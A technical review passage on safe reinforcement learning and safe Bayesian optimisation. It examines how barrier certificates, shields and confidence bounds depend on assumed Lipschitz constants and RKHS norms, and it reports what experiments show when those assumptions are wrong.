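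Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, removed the separate verification step. Their program trains the network on whole sets of states, and the training loss measures the worst value the certificate's conditions could take anywhere in those sets. When the loss reaches zero, the certificate is valid. On 13 benchmark systems with two to nine state variables, training succeeded in all ten runs on each. It averaged under six seconds on twelve of the systems and 19 seconds on the other. By comparison, a uniform grid in nine dimensions with τ = 0.01 would have about 4 × 10²⁶ cells. On a system with eight variables, FOSSIL, an older tool that alternates between training and checking, succeeded in eight of ten runs and averaged 48 seconds, compared with one second for the new method.

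The system that took 19 seconds has only two variables, but its equations contain exponential and trigonometric terms, so the number of variables was not the main difficulty. When Kranzlmüller and colleagues tried other network sizes and settings on this system, the success rate ranged from 0% to 90%. Someone therefore still has to find settings that work for each new system, although a failed attempt produces no certificate rather than a false one.

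*LLM2Cert* (2026) uses a language model to propose certificates and checks them with SMT solvers and the proof checker Lean.

### Proofs about a learned model

These verifiers need the dynamics as an explicit formula or program. If engineers supply a model learned from data, the proof applies only to that model. Li and colleagues show how to include disturbances of bounded size, and engineers could treat the model's error as such a disturbance. They would then need to bound that error in states the system has not visited, which calibration was supposed to do.

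Wang and Zhu's method, VELM, uses this approach. It fits a formula made of ordinary mathematical operations to the data and adds an error range as wide as the largest error seen so far. It then computes every state that a simplified controller could reach in this model, and a shield keeps the agent among those states. If the next state falls outside the model's range with probability less than 0.1% at each step, the theorem gives a probability of at least 82% that the agent is safe after 200 steps. In tests on ten simulated systems, VELM had almost no violations apart from those of its first policy, which explored without protection. However, the theorem requires an upper bound on the error in every state, at least with high probability, and future errors can exceed the largest error in past data.

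Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, avoid an error range by assuming more about the form of the dynamics. They note that earlier work on learned Lyapunov functions for unknown systems assumed known Lipschitz constants. Their method instead requires a list of terms, such as x₁, sin² x₁ and e^(−x₁), that includes every term in the true dynamics, so only the coefficients are unknown. If the measurements are noise-free and varied enough, a short run determines the true dynamics exactly, even in states the system has never visited. In their main example, with two state variables and six candidate terms, a single trajectory of length 7 was enough.

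They also relaxed the certificate's conditions. In their version, unsafe states have high values, and the value may rise a little from one step to the next if it is no higher after k steps than at the start. For the example, an SMT solver verified a certificate with k = 2 that would have failed the usual one-step condition.

When engineers know a system's equations except for a few coefficients, the list of terms may be easier to justify than a Lipschitz constant. But the list accounts for slip in the robot's worn gear only if someone included a term for it. Without that term, the solver could certify lean angles as safe even though the real robot would fall at them.

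## Planning many steps ahead with a learned model

A Lyapunov function or a barrier certificate lets an agent judge its safety one step at a time. An agent that has neither must predict where its actions will lead many steps later. It measures only the starting state, so each prediction after the first builds on the previous one and carries its error forward.

### How a small model error grows

Suppose the agent follows a fixed policy. Let f give the true next state under this policy, let f̂ be the learned model of f, and suppose that no single prediction is wrong by more than ε. Write e_t for the distance between the predicted state ŝ_t and the true state s_t after t steps, so that e_0 = 0. Two errors add up at each step. The model is wrong by up to ε, and it also starts from a state that is off by e_t, a difference that the dynamics can multiply by up to their Lipschitz constant L:

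e_{t+1} = |f̂(ŝ_t) − f(s_t)| ≤ |f̂(ŝ_t) − f(ŝ_t)| + |f(ŝ_t) − f(s_t)| ≤ ε + L e_t.

The error is therefore at most ε after one step, ε + Lε after two and ε + Lε + L²ε after three. After T steps,

e_T ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^(T−1)) = ε(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

(If L = 1, the sum is simply Tε.) For ε = 0.01 the bound takes these values:

| L | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.099 | 0.1 |
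| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | none |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 455 | none |

If these are degrees of lean and L = 1.2, the robot on the platform, which acts 20 times a second, could be up to a quarter of a degree from its predicted lean after half a second. After two and a half seconds the bound is more than a full turn, so it no longer rules out any angle. More data help only slowly, because even a model ten times as accurate reaches the same bound only about 13 steps, or two thirds of a second, later.

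No proof can tighten the bound without further assumptions, because some systems attain it. If the true dynamics are f(s) = 1.2s and the model is f̂(s) = 1.2s + 0.01, the error after 10 steps equals the bound, about 0.26.

*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) proved a bound of this form for stochastic systems. The argument also works if f and f̂ are swapped, so L can be the learned model's Lipschitz constant, which engineers can compute. They still need a value of ε that holds in states the agent has not visited.

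Feedback can slow or stop the growth of the error. An agent that fixes its motor settings in advance does not correct a deviation while it carries them out, but a policy that reacts to the measured state can push the robot back. Suppose s′ = 1.2s + a. With actions fixed in advance, L is 1.2. With the policy a = −0.3s, the dynamics become s′ = 0.9s, and the error never exceeds 0.1.

To claim this benefit, the designer has to know how the policy and the dynamics interact. The general bound L_f(1 + L_π), which Berkenkamp and colleagues used for their pendulum, assumes that every reaction of the policy adds to the differences. Here it gives 1.2 × 1.3 = 1.56, which is worse than the 1.2 without feedback.

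### Plans that end in a safe place

If an agent can always get back to a region where a simple controller keeps it safe, it only has to predict its future as far as that region. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea. In *model predictive control*, the agent plans several actions ahead, carries out the first, measures the new state and plans again. The paper's controller surrounds each predicted state with an ellipsoid meant to contain the true state with high probability. Every ellipsoid must satisfy the constraints, and the last must lie inside the safe region. If the agent can't find a new plan, it carries out the rest of the old one, which still ends in the safe region.

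*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) builds a shield from similar ellipsoids. When the learned policy proposes an action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took it and then followed a linear backup policy for N steps. The shield allows the action if every predicted ellipsoid is safe and the last lies inside an *invariant set*, which the system never leaves under the backup policy. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

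The safety theorem adds up the risks of the individual checks with a union bound. If each check may fail with probability 0.0001, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with probability at least 90%. The theorem has these premises:

- The designers have a backup policy and an invariant set for it, and the agent starts inside that set.
- The dynamics and the backup policy are Lipschitz continuous.
- The Gaussian process model is calibrated, which may itself fail with probability δ.
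- The predicted states are so close to normally distributed that skewness and other higher-order features don't matter.

The last premise is an approximation, because a normal distribution passed through a nonlinear function is no longer normal. At each step, the program replaces the result with the normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. Goodall and Belardinelli found that the predictions were roughly normal in most test environments.

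At the end of training, the shielded agent violated no constraints in ten simulated tasks, each run five times. Two algorithms that limit only the expected cost violated constraints in eight and nine of the tasks. Earlier in training, however, the shielded agent also violated constraints, because the model was not yet well calibrated. The theorem does not cover that period, which is a serious gap in a method for staying safe while learning. The program also fitted the kernel's parameters to the data and used a faster approximation of Gaussian process regression, so there is no proof of when the model becomes calibrated.

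In the hardest task, a simulated one-legged robot with eleven state variables had to hop forward without falling. The shield intervened at every step, and the robot stayed upright for all 1,000 steps but earned no reward for moving forward. This result is evidence only about the backup policy's safety, because the learned policy never controlled the robot.

### Pessimism about safety, optimism about reward

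A shield can keep an agent safe, but it doesn't guide its exploration. Many recent methods choose experiments by considering all *plausible models*, meaning all dynamics within the learned model's error bounds. These methods are pessimistic about safety, permitting a policy only if it is safe under every plausible model. They are optimistic about reward, choosing the permitted policy that could earn the most under some plausible model.

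Suppose a policy may do at most 5 units of damage. Depending on the model, policy A does 0 to 1 units and earns 4 to 5 points, B does 1 to 4 units and earns 2 to 9 points, and C does 0 to 30 units and earns 5 to 12 points. An agent that assumes the worst about damage and the best about points rules out C and chooses B over A. Either B earns more than A would have, or the agent learns that the models predicting 9 points were wrong.

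An agent that is optimistic about reward can still get stuck, as Sui and colleagues found when they compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule. Here, the agent may never learn whether C is harmless if it runs A and B only for their rewards. The methods below therefore also send the agent to uncertain states to gather information.

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) proved in *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models* that an agent can explore this way in one continuous run, without being reset to its starting point. Each plan must obey the constraints and end in a safe set under every plausible model. Under at least one of these models, the plan must also pass through a state where the learned model is very uncertain.

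The agent may never reach that state, since the model that predicted it could be wrong. The deviation is then informative, and the proof establishes this by using the error-growth formula in reverse. If the model was accurate to within ε_c along the whole route, then after h steps the agent must be within ε_c(L^h − 1)/(L − 1) of the plan, plus an allowance for noise. If it is further away, it must have passed through a state where the model's error exceeded ε_c, and it has now taken a measurement there.

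The theorem assumes bounded noise, a known bound on the RKHS norm of each component of the dynamics, and Lipschitz continuity. The agent must also start in a safe set where it can remain under every plausible model, and within which it can steer from any state to any other. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state it ever visits satisfies the constraints. After finitely many rounds, it has also learned enough to find a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach through safe policies.

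The safety half of this proof requires only that the true dynamics be among the plausible models, which depends on the norm bound. It does not use L, which instead determines how much the agent has to learn. Suppose L = 1.2, there is no noise, and the model's uncertainty has a Lipschitz constant of 1. With ε_c = 0.01 and plans of 10 steps, the agent can stop exploring once no reachable state has an uncertainty above 0.27. For plans of 50 steps, the same threshold requires ε_c = 0.000006, which increases the theorem's limit on the number of planning rounds by a factor of nearly three million or more.

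The program checks a finite number of functions sampled from the Gaussian process, since it cannot check infinitely many, and considers only simple feedback policies. Prajapat and colleagues tested it in simulation on a racing car and on a drone that had to fly a heart-shaped path despite aerodynamic disturbances. In both tasks, its total performance shortfall relative to an agent that knew the dynamics was about a tenth that of two simpler methods. Planning took 32 milliseconds for the car, fast enough for real-time use. The researchers report that safety did not suffer, but these comparisons measure performance rather than accidents, so they mainly show that the program learns quickly.

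### Limits on expected cost

The next methods limit the expected total cost of an episode instead of guaranteeing safety in every state. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) assumes Lipschitz continuous dynamics with a bounded RKHS norm, a Lipschitz continuous cost, Gaussian noise, and at least one safe policy available at the start. For a number of episodes, the agent ignores reward and runs whichever safe policy visits the most uncertain states. It then maximises reward.

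With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, and the final policy is nearly optimal among those the agent could safely reach. The theorem requires a number of exploratory episodes that grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64.

The program differs from the algorithm in the theorem. Finding the plausible model with the highest cost is intractable, so the program simulates a limited number of random trajectories and uses the one with the highest cost. It also replaces the limit with a large penalty for exceeding it. The program incurred no cost in ten episodes on each of two simulated tasks, a pendulum with a speed limit and a pole on a cart. A variant that relied on the model's average prediction did incur costs, as did an explorer with no safety constraint.

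The comparison is good evidence that allowing for uncertainty prevents accidents, but the theorem does not cover the pendulum test. The test's cost limit was zero, and Gaussian noise always has some chance of pushing the pendulum over the speed limit. Every policy therefore has an expected cost above zero, so the safe starting policy that the theorem requires cannot exist.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, do without a separate exploration phase. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious *prior policy*, which might come from a simulator or from recorded data, and uses it as a backup. Before each action, the program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and following the prior policy from then on. If the limit is 10, the cost so far is 4 and the estimate is 5, the agent may act. If the estimate is 7, the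 prior policy takes over. (This leaves aside the discount that SOOPER applies to later costs.)

SOOPER trains its main policy inside the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the prior policy would have to take over. The agent then receives the reward that the prior policy could be relied on to earn from there. The agent learns to avoid takeovers whenever it can safely earn more by itself, and ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms are enough to train it.

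The safety theorem assumes Gaussian noise, a calibrated model, a known norm bound, and known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, reward and cost. The prior policy must be safe under every model plausible at the start, and its expected further cost from any state must be no higher than that of the best policy that respects the limit. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is within the limit in every episode. A second theorem shows that the average shortfall in reward per episode shrinks towards zero.

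To make the cost estimate pessimistic, SOOPER adds a penalty proportional to the model's standard deviation at each step. For a system with four state variables, a maximum cost of 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99, β = 4 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the theorem's penalty factor is 11,880. A model standard deviation of 0.001 then adds about 12 to the estimated cost of a step, when the true cost can be at most 1. With these values, the prior policy would remain in control until the model was extremely accurate.

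### How Gaussian noise removes the exponential factor

These bounds on expected cost do not contain the factor L^T, because Gaussian noise permits a different argument. Vignola and colleagues use that argument in their algorithm, Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL).

If the true system and the model start in the same state and both have Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ_w, their next states have Gaussian distributions whose means are at most ε apart. When ε is much smaller than σ_w, these distributions overlap almost completely. One can therefore pair up the random outcomes so that, except with probability at most ε/σ_w, both systems land in exactly the same state and the dynamics have no difference to magnify.

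Over T steps, the probability that the two systems ever separate is at most Tε/σ_w. If they do, their total costs can differ by at most T C_max, where C_max is the highest possible cost of one step. The expected costs therefore differ by at most

T² C_max ε/σ_w.

The comparison with the Lipschitz argument uses L = 1.2, σ_w = 0.1, and a per-step cost that lies between 0 and 1 and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The table shows how accurate each one-step prediction must be to keep the error in an episode's expected cost to at most 1.

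| Steps in the episode | Largest ε by the Lipschitz argument | Largest ε by the Gaussian argument |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| 50 | 0.000004 | 0.00004 |
| 100 | 0.0000000005 | 0.00001 |

The Lipschitz argument is better for short episodes, but for long ones it requires an accuracy that no amount of data could realistically provide.

The Gaussian argument needs independent noise of known size in every state variable at every step. Many small, unrelated disturbances might look like this, but a steady wind would not. Because σ_w is in the denominator, a more precise machine gets a weaker guarantee: halving the noise doubles the bound, and with no noise the bound is infinite. Gaussian noise also has no maximum, so any state is possible in principle and the theorem can limit only an expected cost. A policy that causes rare but severe accidents may satisfy such a limit. Vignola and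 colleagues note that a broader class of noise would require Lipschitz assumptions, and the data needed would again grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

SBSRL also avoids searching for the worst plausible model. Before learning starts, it draws M complete dynamics functions from the Gaussian process. It accepts a policy only if the expected cost under every one of them is below the limit by a margin. If M is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ at least one of the functions is within a distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. The agent does not need to identify which one. The margin, ζ√n T² C_max/σ_w for n state variables, covers the difference in expected cost between that function and the real system.

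As data arrive, the program clips each function to the model's current error bounds. It also requires every policy to encounter a minimum amount of model uncertainty, and learning ends when no safe policy meets this requirement. The theorem assumes a known norm bound B and a starting policy that is safe by a margin under every model the prior knowledge allows. Under these assumptions, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

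The theorem requires

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))),

where exp(−φ(ζ)) is the probability that a randomly drawn function stays within ζ of the prior mean everywhere. For n = 4, B = 3 and δ = 0.05, M has to be about 200 million even if φ(ζ) is zero, and a small ζ makes it larger still.

The experiments with Gaussian processes used 30 samples. In a system with four state variables, 30 samples satisfy the formula at δ = 0.05 only if B²/2 + φ(ζ) is below 0.59. This means ζ must be so large that more than half of all functions drawn from the prior lie within ζ of the prior mean everywhere. Being within ζ of the truth would then mean very little, and the safety margin would be huge.

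Vignola and colleagues ran SBSRL five times on each of two tasks, the pendulum and the pole on a cart. The main experiments drew each transition independently, which is quicker but not covered by the theory, and produced no violations. Drawing the functions before learning, as in the theorem, also produced no violations. When the program redrew the functions from the updated model after each episode, it exceeded the cart task's limit of 1.5 by 0.025 on average. A version that used only the average prediction violated the limits on both tasks.

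The researchers describe the theorem's bound as a worst case and observe that far fewer samples are enough in practice. But with 30 samples, the proof gives no reason to expect any of them to be close to the truth. The clean record is evidence that the program works on these two tasks, but it does not show that the theorem's conditions held.

### Neural networks in place of Gaussian processes

For camera images or long histories of measurements, ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL replace the Gaussian process with an *ensemble* of neural networks. Like CRABS, they treat the disagreement among the networks as the model's uncertainty. No theorem guarantees that the true error is at most some known multiple of this disagreement, so the safety proofs do not apply.

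A network with random initial weights cannot predict danger, so these versions need data before they can avoid it. As and colleagues gave their agent 200,000 steps of initial data collection, about 4% of the total, during which violations did not count. They also set the strength of the pessimism by hand. In three simulated navigation tasks with camera images, their agent exceeded its cost limit much less than three other algorithms and earned slightly less reward than one of them. In three harder versions with sparse rewards, it exceeded the limit only once.

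Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies in simulators with deliberately altered dynamics and then continued learning under the correct ones. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning in all five tasks. The measured costs are averages, usually over 128 trajectories, so individual trajectories may have exceeded the limit.

SOOPER also ran on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while receiving 60 commands a second. The prior policy came from a physics simulator. In five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and satisfied the constraint throughout.

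Vignola and colleagues used a similar set-up for SBSRL, with five networks instead of the number of samples the theorem requires. To allow for delays, the program took in 45 numbers at each step, including recent measurements and commands. A safe but mediocre policy first collected 25,000 transitions, about seven minutes of driving. The car then learned for 75 episodes in each of three repetitions. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and its average stayed within the limit, which allowed light contact with the tyres. Even if all 225 episodes had individually stayed within the limit, the true violation rate could still be as high as 1.3% per episode, at 95% confidence.

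Wendl and colleagues present the race-car trials as empirical evidence that their theory carries over to the real world, whereas Vignola and colleagues write that their neural network version "does not inherit the GP theorems". The second description is more accurate, and it fits both programs. A correctly proved theorem needs no support from experiments, but its premises do, and an experiment can test a premise only if the program relies on it. If the car had used error bounds computed from a stated norm bound B, a prediction outside those bounds would have counted against B, and a long run of predictions within them would have given it some support. The programs on the car computed no such bounds, so the trials could not test B.

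The trials also included a version of SBSRL that started from the same data but applied the cost limit only to the average of the five networks' predictions. This version incurred higher costs during training, so requiring safety under all five networks made a measurable difference on this car.

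## Where the smoothness bound comes from, and what happens when it is wrong

The theorems behind these methods assume a known Lipschitz constant L, a known bound B on the RKHS norm, or both. Someone has to supply these values before the machine starts exploring. Data from the machine can show that a proposed bound is too small, but they cannot show that it is large enough.

### A dip between two measurements

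Suppose an agent measures a safety score at points 0.1 apart, without noise, and gets 0.9 every time. Scores below zero are unsafe. Midway between two of these points, the true score could still dip to −0.1. If it falls and rises in straight lines, it changes by 1 over a distance of 0.05 on each side, which is a slope of 20. An agent that assumes the slope is at most L = 2 concludes that no score between the two points is below 0.8, and treats the bottom of the dip as safe.

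The same construction works for any finite set of exact measurements. Let s be the steepest slope between any two of them. The true constant is at least s, because the function changes that fast on average between those two points. But for any larger number L, some function fits all the data and has exactly that constant. It connects neighbouring measurements with straight lines, except for one pair, which it connects with a V whose sides have slopes -L and L. The data therefore rule out only values below s. With several inputs, a cone-shaped pit replaces the V.

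More measurements make the gaps smaller but don't close them. A dip of depth 1 can still fit between measurements spaced 0.01 apart if its sides have a slope of at least 200. With dense data, then, any deep dip between measurements must be steep. Engineers may have good reason to think that their machine does nothing so abrupt, but that reason comes from what they know about the machine, not from the measurements.

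Noise weakens even the lower bound. If the robot's lean goes from 10 degrees to 8 in one measurement and from 10.5 to 9.5 in another, the slope between them is 3. If each reading of the next lean may be off by up to 0.1 degrees, the data show only that L is at least 2.6.

### Sampling only where it is safe

A larger problem is that the agent can't measure where it most needs to. It must estimate L from safe measurements, but it needs L to know which measurements are safe. Fiedler and colleagues therefore reject data-based estimates of L when the agent must avoid every accident.

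A smoothness bound estimated inside the initial safe set may not hold outside it. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose distance from its goal is multiplied by a number a at every step. With a = 0.9999 the system slowly approaches the goal, and with a = 1.0001 it moves away exponentially. If it starts at a distance of 1, then after 100,000 steps it is about 0.00005 away in the first case and about 22,000 away in the second. An engineer who tests only values of a up to 0.9999 would find that the slope of the final distance with respect to a is at most about 4.5, and would miss the average slope of about 110 million between 0.9999 and 1.0001.

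Records from another machine, or from an earlier period of operation, can be used to estimate the bound without risky new exploration. But someone had to take the risk of collecting them, and they help only if the machine that produced them behaved like the current one. Data from a hundred robots with sound ankles would not reveal a worn gear in this robot's ankle.

### Estimators and what they assume

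Several methods estimate L anyway, and each relies on an assumption about what happens between the measurements. The simplest multiplies the steepest observed slope by a safety factor such as 1.1. This works if the measurements were taken close to where the function is steepest. Noise can also make the estimate far too large. If readings can be wrong by up to 0.1, two measurements of a flat function taken 0.01 apart can differ by 0.2, which looks like a slope of 20.

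The observed slopes give a true upper bound on L if one also assumes a limit H on how fast the slope changes. For exact measurements spaced h apart along a single input, the true slope between two neighbours exceeds the observed slope by at most Hh/2. For H = 10, h = 0.1 and a steepest observed slope of 1.5, L is at most 2. Between two equal measurements, the function can then dip below them by at most Hh²/8, or 0.0125. But H is the Lipschitz constant of the slope, so data can bound it only from below, as with L.

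A statistical method that Wood and Zhang published in 1996 estimates the steepest slope from the observed ones. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, suggest applying it to data recorded before exploration starts. The method draws many batches of random pairs from the data, records the steepest slope in each batch, and fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for the largest value in a sample, to those slopes. The distribution's upper limit is the estimate of L, which can be higher than any slope in the data.

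The fit assumes that slopes become rarer in a regular way as they approach the maximum, so the steepest slope can be estimated from the fairly steep ones. That may be reasonable for rolling terrain, but if a gear works normally up to 10 degrees and then slips, slopes measured below 10 degrees don't indicate how steep the change will be at the slip. Yang and colleagues did not use the method in their experiments, where they knew the equations of the simulated systems.

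Even an estimator with suitable assumptions may need a great deal of data. *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) proves lower bounds on the number of samples that any method needs, with and without noise. A rough calculation shows why this number grows with the number of inputs. If the slope changes at a rate of at most H, it may come within ε of its maximum only in a region about ε/H across, and some measurements have to fall in that region. With each input between 0 and 1 and H/ε = 10, this takes about 10 evenly spaced measurements for one input and about a million for six.

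Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, states that nobody can estimate an upper bound on L from data unless they have sampled every point. Despite its title, the paper constructs a *lower* confidence bound. For each candidate value λ, the method finds the function with a Lipschitz constant of at most λ that best fits the averages of repeated noisy measurements. It rejects λ if that fit is worse than noise alone would explain, and it rejects the true constant with a probability of at most α. The bound is the smallest value that the method does not reject. In the example of the two leans, a function with a constant of 2.6 must miss the two averages by a total of at least 0.2 degrees, so whether the method rejects 2.6 depends on how noisy the measurements are.

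The proof assumes normally distributed noise, more than three repetitions at each point, and points drawn independently from a fixed distribution. As the number of points grows, the method eventually rejects every value below the true constant. Keslin therefore proposes the bound as an estimate of L, and suggests raising α to make it overshoot more often. But α sets only an upper limit on how often this happens. With α = 0.9, the estimate reaches or exceeds the true constant in at most 90% of cases, and possibly far fewer, so it does not give the minimum probability that a safety theorem requires. An exploring agent also doesn't sample from a distribution that covers all states. If the robot never leans more than 10 degrees, the estimate approaches the constant for that range.

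### Why an RKHS norm is harder to bound

The engineers who built a robot may know enough to bound a slope, for example that its margin of safety shrinks by no more than 3 centimetres per degree of lean. They have no comparable knowledge that translates into a bound on an RKHS norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) reviews the known formulas for the norm and concludes that, except in trivial cases, deriving a numerical upper bound from typical engineering knowledge is impossible at present. Some formulas approach the norm from below and require exact values of the function. Others write it as a weighted sum or an integral, which shows what the norm penalises but not how large it is for a given machine.

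One of these formulas treats the function as a mixture of waves and penalises short wavelengths. With the squared-exponential kernel, the penalty rises extremely fast as the wavelength shrinks. For a long train of small ripples whose wavelength equals the length scale ℓ, halving the wavelength doubles their slope but multiplies their norm by about 2.7 million. To bound the norm, an engineer would have to rule out ripples that no sensor could detect and that would hardly affect safety.

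The norm also depends on the kernel. If a function equals 1 at one point and −1 at a point 0.5 away, its norm is at least 3.0 for length scale ℓ = 1 and at least 5.7 for ℓ = 2. A bound that is valid for one length scale may therefore be invalid for another on the same machine.

As with slopes, data can't provide the upper bound that safety requires. Without noise, the regression's prediction is the function with the smallest norm that fits the measurements, so its norm is only a lower bound on the true function's norm.

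### What happened when the bound was wrong

Programmers have usually guessed the confidence multiplier β instead of computing it from a bound on the norm. Fiedler and colleagues list implementations that fix it at 2, 3 or 4, and many of these worked well. But β is the main safety mechanism in SafeOpt, the algorithm that enlarges a safe set from nearby measurements, so tuning it by trial and error on the machine risks the accidents it should prevent.

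To see how often a guess fails, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions of one input, each with a norm of exactly 10. They first tested the error bounds alone, creating 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements for each function and computing bounds with β = 2. On average, the function left its bounds at one or more inputs in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. This count varied greatly between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882. The test is demanding because the measurements covered only a quarter of the interval on which they checked the bounds, but a valid β has to work everywhere.

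A wrong error bound doesn't always cause an accident, so they also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function, with 20 measurements per run. They set the safety threshold a little below each function's average value, so that every function had safe and unsafe regions. They gave the algorithm a valid Lipschitz constant, 1.1 times the steepest slope they found on a fine grid. The versions of SafeOpt differed only in β. One used β = 2, and the others calculated β from an assumed norm B, with a permitted failure probability of 1%. The last row of the table is for LoSBO, a variant that needs no norm.

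| Version | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

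(Final performance is how far the chosen option scores above the threshold, as a percentage of the best possible.)

On the function where it did worst, SafeOpt with β = 2 broke the constraint in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. With the norm bound B set to 2.5, it did so in 1,338. With the correct norm, which limits the expected number of such runs to 100, it never broke the constraint. Since β is always larger than B, a valid β for these functions is above 10, more than five times the usual guess of 2.

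The valid Lipschitz constant did not prevent these accidents, because SafeOpt also needs a valid lower bound on the score at each measured point.

The theorem's 1% limit applies to each function separately, so the average of 0.86% for B = 2.5 does not mean that every function is within the limit. An engineer has one machine rather than a random sample of a hundred, and if that machine resembles the worst function, its risk of an accident is 13%.

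A wrong kernel can also cause safety violations when the norm is right. In another test, with Matérn kernels, the regression used a length scale four times too long, and Fiedler and colleagues report violations in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) on the worst function. They also report an overall rate of 12.57%. The two figures can't both be correct, because an average can't exceed the worst case, but both are far above 1%. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt and similar algorithms, as programmers use them, produce cautious behaviour rather than the strict safety that the theory describes.

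### When caution stops exploration

Choosing a bound so large that it must be valid can keep a run from ever starting. In the table, 30% of runs never got started even with the correct norm, and 68% never did with twice the correct norm. After one measurement, the regression in these tests had a standard deviation of about 0.1 at the measured point, so with β above 10 the lower bound there was more than 1 below the predicted score. A starting option that scored 0.9 above the threshold was therefore not enough to certify even its nearest neighbour. Repeating the measurement narrows the interval, but each repetition uses up one of the 20 measurements.

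In an example by Tokmak and colleagues, a norm bound five times too large left the algorithm unable to classify any option as safe. Nobody knows in advance whether a bound is merely cautious or too large to use, because engineers have no intuition for what counts as a large norm.

Setting L too high can have the same effect, and the change can be abrupt. Yang and colleagues tested an algorithm that keeps a list of possible next states for every state and action, and removes those that would violate the Lipschitz bound given what it has observed. Their test system was a simulated object whose position and speed are whole numbers, with a true constant of 1.73. With L set to 1.73 or 1.90, the algorithm eventually explored everything that was safe. With L = 2.00 it explored 1.08%, and with L = 2.50 only 0.84%. The whole numbers probably explain the sudden drop. If two state-action pairs are 1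 apart, their next states can be 2 apart when L = 2.00 but not when L = 1.90, and no two grid points are between 1.90 and 2.00 apart. On a simulated pendulum, raising L from 3 to 4 cut the explored share from 52% to 9%.

Yang and colleagues advise starting with an overestimate of L and lowering it until the algorithm finds a reasonable solution, without going below the true value. It is hard to know when to stop, because success doesn't show that the bound is still valid. If exploration starts to succeed at L = 1.9, that value may be a valid but less cautious bound, or it may be so low that the agent has begun to accept unsafe actions. The two cases look the same until the agent has an accident.

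### Removing the norm from the safety proof

Fiedler and colleagues' answer is Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). Bayesian optimisation searches for the best option with the help of a probabilistic model, such as a Gaussian process. LoSBO adds an option to the safe set only if the latest measurement, minus a noise bound E and minus L times the distance from the measured option to the new one, is at least the safety threshold. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which safe option to measure next.

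The safety proof works like SafeOpt's, with the noise bound in place of the Gaussian process's error bounds. If L and E are valid, safety is certain rather than just probable. Measurements stay safe even if the kernel, the norm and β are all wrong, so engineers can tune β freely, including during a run. In the experiments, neither LoSBO nor SafeOpt with the correct norm had an unsafe run. LoSBO performed better, apparently because it used an optimistic setting, β = 2.

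The experiments met every condition of LoSBO's theorem. Fiedler and colleagues computed L from the true function, which is impossible on a real machine, and never tried a value that was too low. The absence of accidents therefore shows that the program follows the theory. LoSBO's performance is more informative, because no theorem guarantees that it will find the best option it could safely reach. The researchers suspect that it fails to explore properly in some unusual cases, although they did not encounter one. They also developed a version that doesn't use a grid and tested it on functions with up to ten inputs, again computing L from the functions themselves.

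The noise bound, E, deserves as much scrutiny as L. Normally distributed noise has no maximum, so any choice of E can fail. If engineers set E to three standard deviations, each reading has about a 0.135% chance of being too high by more than E. The chance of at least one such reading is 2.7% over 20 measurements and 74% over 1,000. Such a reading need not cause an accident, but the proof no longer applies after it. In the experiments the noise had a maximum, and the researchers set E to twice that value to prevent false alarms, in which a safe option near the threshold gives a reading below it and triggers an emergency stop.

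LoSBO gives engineers less to justify, though it does not solve the problem of the hidden dip. They need a limit on how fast the score can change and a limit on sensor errors, and they can discuss both in physical terms.

### Estimating the norm with a statistical guarantee

Other researchers have kept the norm and tried to learn it. PACSBO, the 2024 algorithm of Tokmak and colleagues, generates thousands of random functions that pass close to the measurements and calculates the norm of each. Its estimate of B must be at least their average norm plus a statistical margin. With few measurements, the functions vary widely between the measured points, so the estimate is high. It falls as data accumulate. In three examples with a true norm of 1, the minimum estimate was 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

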